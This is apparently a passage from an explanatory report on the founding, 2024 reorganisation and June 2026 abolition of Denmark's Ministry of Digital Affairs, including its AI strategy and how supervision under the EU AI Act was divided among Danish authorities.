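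The pairing with gender equality is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears. Bjerre's predecessor had combined gender equality with transport, an unrelated subject, so the government may just have needed a new place for it. A shortage of posts also doesn't explain why Bjerre got a whole ministry, since Frederiksen could have placed a digital minister inside the Ministry of Finance, as Løkke Rasmussen did with Løhde in 2016. The coalition was also willing to create more posts later. Its August 2024 reshuffle raised the number of ministers from 23 to 25, the most in any Danish government, according to DKNyt's *Fire nye ministre i rekordstor regering*.

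The need for posts therefore helps to explain the timing and the odd combination of subjects. Outside demand and the growth of EU regulation explain why the coalition chose digitalisation. Giving the field its own department fits Bjerre's argument that it no longer belonged under the Ministry of Finance. It is not known how much each consideration mattered to the three leaders.

### The case against a small ministry

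The main argument against the new structure is that it separated responsibility for digitalisation from the power to make other ministries cooperate. Every ministry uses IT, and each has its own budget and priorities. A finance minister who wants them to use a common system can raise the matter when they ask for money, whereas a digital minister with a small department has to persuade them. If the purpose was to create the coordinating authority that the partnership wanted, moving the agency away from the ministry that controls spending could weaken it.

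The Ministry of Finance kept the government IT council and Statens It in 2022, which strengthens this objection. Bjerre was responsible for common systems such as MitID, but had limited means of stopping another ministry's project from going wrong. In June 2024 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, who had chaired parliament's digital committee, asked for a joint hearing with several ministers on delays and rising costs in public IT projects. The request appears in Bjerre's speaking notes for the hearing, *Digitaliseringsminister og minister for ligestilling Marie Bjerres talepapir* (2024). A joint hearing is normal when a problem involves several ministries, but it also shows that the digital minister could not answer for public IT alone.

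One argument is that digital policy needs a politician whose main job is to push it forward. Daniel Thornton made this case in Britain before the general election of June 2017, in *We need a minister for digital government*. He argued that digital government had lost visible leadership after Francis Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and that ministers had then avoided large decisions, including the choice of a system for verifying citizens' identity across government. Denmark's experience only partly supports the argument, because the country introduced MitID in 2021 under the Ministry of Finance, when it had no digital minister. Maude's post was also at the centre of the British government, so his example supports having a minister for digital government more than moving the work to a small ministry.

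Bjerre's answer was that the Ministry of Finance saw digitalisation too narrowly. A ministry whose task is to control spending has good reasons to promote digital letters and common logins, but less reason to address surveillance at work or the needs of people who cannot use a screen. However, as Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet noted in the Digitalisation Council's terms of reference, the Ministry of Finance's own strategy of May 2022 already included principles on ethics and on helping everyone get by in a digital society, regardless of skill. The difference was therefore partly in emphasis. The new minister took over the agency, its systems and the account for joint digital projects with municipalities and regions, which still gave her money to bargain with.

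The objection is weakest for EU legislation. Control over other ministries' budgets helps little in Brussels, and a minister with few other duties may have more time for a long negotiation.

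## How did the mandate change in 2024, and why was the ministry abolished in 2026?

The ministry became responsible for regulating technology companies on 29 August 2024, twenty months after its founding. Frederiksen reshuffled her government that day and turned the joint ministry into the Ministry of Digital Affairs. She abolished it on 3 June 2026, after a general election and a change of coalition, through a resolution that includes no reason for the decision.

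### The resolution of August 2024

Frederiksen proposed the changes to King Frederik (Statsministeriet, 2024). Five ministries transferred work to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and it lost responsibility for two subjects.

| Subject | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of technology companies, the Center for Tech, DSA supervision and the secretariat of the expert group on technology giants | Business | Digital Affairs |
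| Social media and gaming, with the Centre for Social Media, Tech and Democracy | Culture | Digital Affairs |
| Telecoms, including radio frequencies and masts | Climate, Energy and Utilities | Digital Affairs |
| The civil registration system (CPR), which gives residents their personal numbers | Interior and Health | Digital Affairs |
| Digitalisation, including the secretariat of the public-sector AI task force | Finance | Digital Affairs |
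| Gender equality | The joint ministry | Environment |
| Digital information security, including the NIS2 directive | The joint ministry | Resilience and preparedness |

Bjerre became minister for Europe, with responsibility for Denmark's EU presidency. Caroline Stage Olsen, a special adviser from the Moderates, succeeded her, so the post passed from Venstre to another coalition party.

The transfer from the Business ministry mattered most for the regulation of technology companies. Stage took over supervision under the DSA and the other EU laws on these companies, except the DMA, so a large platform still came under two Danish ministers.

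The ministry lost most of its work on security. The joint ministry and the Ministry of Defence had shared the task of applying NIS2, an EU directive that requires a high common level of cyber security. Frederiksen moved both ministries' shares of this work to a new ministry for resilience and preparedness (Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab), along with the national cyber security strategy and the hotline for digital security. The new ministry also took over telecoms security from the Ministry of Defence, while Stage became responsible for telecoms laws and supply.

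As in 2022, the ministries had to work out the details afterwards. Stage wrote to parliament's digital committee on 6 September that her ministry was still discussing the practical side of the transfer with the other ministries (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024).

Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Organisationsdiagram*, an organisation chart sent to the committee in the following parliamentary year, shows the resulting structure. One division of the department handled digital growth, telecoms, grants for smaller companies, and the regulation and supervision of technology and games, so it had to both help digital businesses grow and supervise some of them. The centre from the Ministry of Culture worked on age verification, harmful content and disinformation. The Digitalisation Council and the expert group on technology giants, which had been under separate ministers since 2022, now belonged to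 the same ministry.

### What the Ministry of Finance still had

The Ministry of Finance gave up responsibility for digitalisation and IT in December 2022, but it still had digital work to hand over in August 2024. Some of that work had begun after the digital ministry was founded. For example, the Ministry of Finance provided the secretariat for the AI task force, which the government set up in 2024, when Bjerre had been digital minister for more than a year.

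The Ministry of Finance also kept Statens It and the government IT council, so the reshuffle gave Stage more subjects to regulate but no more control over other ministries' IT projects.

### The AI strategy and the task force

In December 2024 the government published a strategy for artificial intelligence, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024). Besides the task force, the government planned a research centre to advise authorities and companies, a secure platform for developing Danish language models, and free access to Danish text data. The four initiatives had a combined budget of about 133 million kroner, most of it for the years to 2027.

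The task force had the broadest assignment, which was to spread AI across the public sector. The government ran it with the associations KL and Danish Regions. It first had to set targets, including how many person-years of work AI could free up by 2030, and choose the sectors where projects should begin. It would then propose specific systems, and could suggest changing laws or organisational arrangements that stood in the way.

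The strategy gives examples of suitable uses. In breast cancer screening, AI can replace one of the two specialists who assess each X-ray. In home care, speech recognition could reduce the time staff spend on documentation. A municipality could use AI to check whether a building application is complete before a caseworker starts on it.

These aims were close to the Ministry of Finance's older view of digitalisation as a way to save labour, which Bjerre had considered too narrow. The task force also depended on money from outside the ministry. Its budget for 2025–27 was 30.6 million kroner. The parties planned to pay for its later work and for the AI systems through the annual economic agreements with municipalities and regions, so the minister could promote a system but depended on those negotiations to fund its introduction.

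The government, KL and Danish Regions also linked the task force to their next joint plan, *Den fællesoffentlige digitaliseringsstrategi 2026-2029*. In the foreword, Stage and the leaders of the two associations wrote that the plan should be seen in close connection with the task force's work.

The preface to the government's strategy argues that society should worry more about doing too little with AI than about doing slightly too much, though the same ministry was about to start enforcing the AI Act's bans.

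### Who enforces the AI Act in Denmark?

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect on 2 February 2025, and further rules followed that August. As an EU regulation it applies directly in Denmark, but parliament had to decide which authorities would enforce it and what powers they would have.

On 26 February 2025, Stage Olsen presented a bill to parliament on supervision of the banned uses of AI (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). An earlier draft (*Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning om kunstig intelligens*) had named two supervisory authorities, but the bill added a third for the courts. It became law on 14 May and took effect on 2 August, six months after the bans did.

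The law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), divides supervision as follows:

- The Agency for Digital Government supervises the bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and reading emotions at work or in education.
- The data protection authority (Datatilsynet) supervises the bans on predicting crime solely from a person's profile and on using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as political opinions.
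- The Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen) supervises the courts' use of banned AI in their administrative work. When a court uses AI in its judicial role, the court itself decides, and its decision can go to a higher court.

The agency is also Denmark's central contact point for the AI Act, and it approves and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems meet the Act's requirements.

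All three authorities can demand information, enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on site. They can order a company to comply and temporarily ban a system that may pose a risk. Breaches of the bans can lead to fines.

The agency's position was awkward because it ran major public IT systems itself and belonged to a ministry that promoted AI. The law offers some protection against political interference, since nobody can appeal an authority's decision to the minister or any other administrative body. But the minister remained responsible for the agency and its budget.

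### Money for enforcement

On 29 April 2025, two weeks before the bill became law, Stage asked parliament's Finance Committee for 20.0 million kroner to start enforcement that year. In the request, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 212* (2025), she proposed 18.0 million for the Agency for Digital Government and 2.0 million for Datatilsynet, all from the government's general reserve.

The 18 million was for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Data Act. The Data Act, which applied from September 2025, gives users access to data from the products they use. The request does not divide the money between the two laws, so the full amount cannot count as spending on AI supervision.

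The agency's share was 5.7 million for salaries and 12.3 million for other running costs. The salary money continued a similar amount from 2024, so the request did not increase the number of state employees. Stage planned what she called a low level of implementation for the Data Act at both authorities and for Datatilsynet's work on the AI Act. In 2025 the work on the AI Act was mainly enforcing the bans and preparing to supervise high-risk systems, which the Act permits under strict conditions.

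The 2025 law did not cover most of that later supervision. On 16 September 2025 the agency asked for comments on a broader bill, with a proposed start date of 2 August 2026. The bill covered both banned uses and high-risk systems, according to the agency's letter, *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025).

Municipalities would have to follow these rules when they used AI in areas such as welfare. Their association, KL, called for a clear, unified system of supervision in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) and warned that having several authorities could cause confusion. Gathering digital policy in one ministry had not removed this problem, because the justice minister was still responsible for general data protection.

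The agency also worked on rules to make AI easier to use in government. In February 2026 it proposed a bill on developing and using AI systems that process personal data in public administration, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New bill* (2026).

### The abolition in June 2026

By then Stage was on maternity leave. Christina Egelund, the minister for higher education and science and a fellow Moderate, had been acting digital minister since 20 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*. One minister therefore oversaw both fields for a time before they were combined in one ministry. This made a merger easier to imagine, but there is no evidence that Stage's leave caused it.

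Denmark held a general election in March 2026, and Frederiksen submitted her government's resignation on the 25th. She took ten weeks to form a new government, which Reuters' *Lars Lokke Rasmussen remains Denmark's foreign minister in new government* (2026) described as a centre-left minority coalition. The Social Democrats and the Moderates stayed in government, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals joined them, and Venstre, the party of the first two digital ministers, left.

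The resolution of 3 June abolished the Ministry of Digital Affairs and moved all its business to Egelund's ministry. That ministry became Forsknings-, Uddannelses- og Digitaliseringsministeriet, officially the Ministry of Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs in English. Frederiksen kept the digital work together but divided the agriculture ministry's work among several ministers.

One plausible explanation for the abolition is that Frederiksen wanted a smaller government. The August 2024 reshuffle had produced a record 25 ministers, while Statsministeriet's *Regeringen Mette Frederiksen III* lists 21. In the same resolution, Frederiksen also abolished the ministries for agriculture and for urban, rural and church affairs, and gave the Europe minister's work to the foreign minister.

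Coalition bargaining may also have played a part, as it may have in 2022. This time four parties had to share fewer posts. By giving digital affairs to Egelund, the Moderates kept responsibility for the field with one fewer minister. This is an inference, because the party leaders negotiated in private.

### Stage's objection and Egelund's reply

Stage called the merger the wrong decision at the handover ceremony, held the same day, and said digitalisation would now be "a hyphen in another ministry", according to a report by the news agency Ritzau in Tidende.dk's *Afgående M-minister kritiserer sammenlægning af ministerier*. She said she had learned as minister that digitalisation was not a niche area and was ultimately about Denmark's future.

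Stage's objection resembled Bjerre's case for founding the ministry, that digital policy needed its own focus. Stage was also losing her post, but that does not make her argument wrong. A minister who is also responsible for universities and research funding has less time for digital policy.

Egelund disagreed, telling the broadcaster TV 2 that the fields overlapped politically and professionally, according to Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026). She said artificial intelligence lies between research and digitalisation and is already part of students' daily lives. In a press release quoted by Omnibus, she added that technological change requires new knowledge and skills in higher education and the labour market.

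The December 2024 strategy supports her on AI, since its AI projects fit naturally in a research ministry. The planned advice centre was to work closely with an existing AI research centre that involves several universities. Three universities and a research institute were developing the Danish language models, and the national research reserve provided 40 million kroner for the two projects.

Egelund's argument explains why AI policy might benefit from the merger, but not why all digital administration should move with it. The civil registration system, telecoms law, MitID and the supervision of online platforms have little to do with universities.

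It is also uncertain whether digital policy lost influence, as Stage feared. It no longer had its own ministry, but it now belonged to a fairly senior minister. Rune Stubager, a political scientist at Aarhus University, told Omnibus that Egelund had gained a seat on the government's coordination committee, where ministers allocate money. Egelund also ranked seventh in the government, unusually high for a minister of higher education and science. Stubager added that AI featured prominently in the government's programme, while universities received little attention.

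Reactions from the technology press and researchers were mixed. Computerworld's *Digitaliseringsministeriet* page carried a headline that the Danish IT industry had a warning for the new minister, while a Computerworld editorial welcomed the new government's plans. Computer scientists at Aarhus University were pleased by 2,000 extra bachelor's places in science and technology and looked forward to working with Egelund, according to the university's *A new government platform with strong digital ambitions*. Later that month, Computerworld's column *Den nye regering har grebet AI-rattet* (2026) praised the government's interest in AI but argued that digitalisation should make life easier for citizens as well as for business and the administration.

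### Where the work stood in late 2026

The June resolution moved all the ministry's business together, so the Agency for Digital Government, its supervision under the AI Act and the ministry's responsibility for DSA supervision came under Egelund, although the resolution did not name the agency, the AI Act or the DSA. Two days later Frederiksen adjusted the division of work again, but Folketingstidende's *6. møde* (2026) shows that this second resolution concerned only economic policy.

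Responsibility for related subjects remained divided:

| Subject | Responsible minister after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agency for Digital Government, AI policy and DSA supervision | Christina Egelund, science, higher education and digital affairs |
| DMA | Martin Lidegaard, business and competitiveness |
| Data protection authority | Nicolai Wammen, justice |
| NIS2 and digital information security | Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, resilience and preparedness |
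| Economic agreements with municipalities and regions | Pia Olsen Dyhr, economy and the interior |
| Gender equality | Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, employment and gender equality |

As chair of parliament's digital committee, Bech-Nielsen had questioned Bjerre about the limits of her ministerial remit. Bech-Nielsen was now responsible for some of the work that the digital ministry had lost in 2024. The economic agreements had moved from the Ministry of Finance in June, so funding to introduce the task force's AI systems across municipalities and regions depended on negotiations led by another minister.

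The merger left the three authorities' powers under the AI Act unchanged. The 2025 law was still in force on 14 July 2026, when the official legal database listed it under Egelund's ministry. According to the business confederation Dansk Industri, the European Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on 7 May to simplify the AI Act, including its requirements for high-risk systems.

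In the summer of 2026, the *Press photos* page of the Ministry of Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs still linked to a separate website for digital affairs, although a single permanent secretary, Hanne Melgaard, headed the merged ministry.

In October, Egelund and Stage, both Moderates, publicly disagreed about who had cancelled a planned trial of an alternative to Microsoft's products, according to B.T.'s *Partikollega afviser ministers forklaring om droppet Microsoft-alternativ* (2026). As minister in 2025, Stage had presented the trial as a first step towards reducing Denmark's digital dependence.
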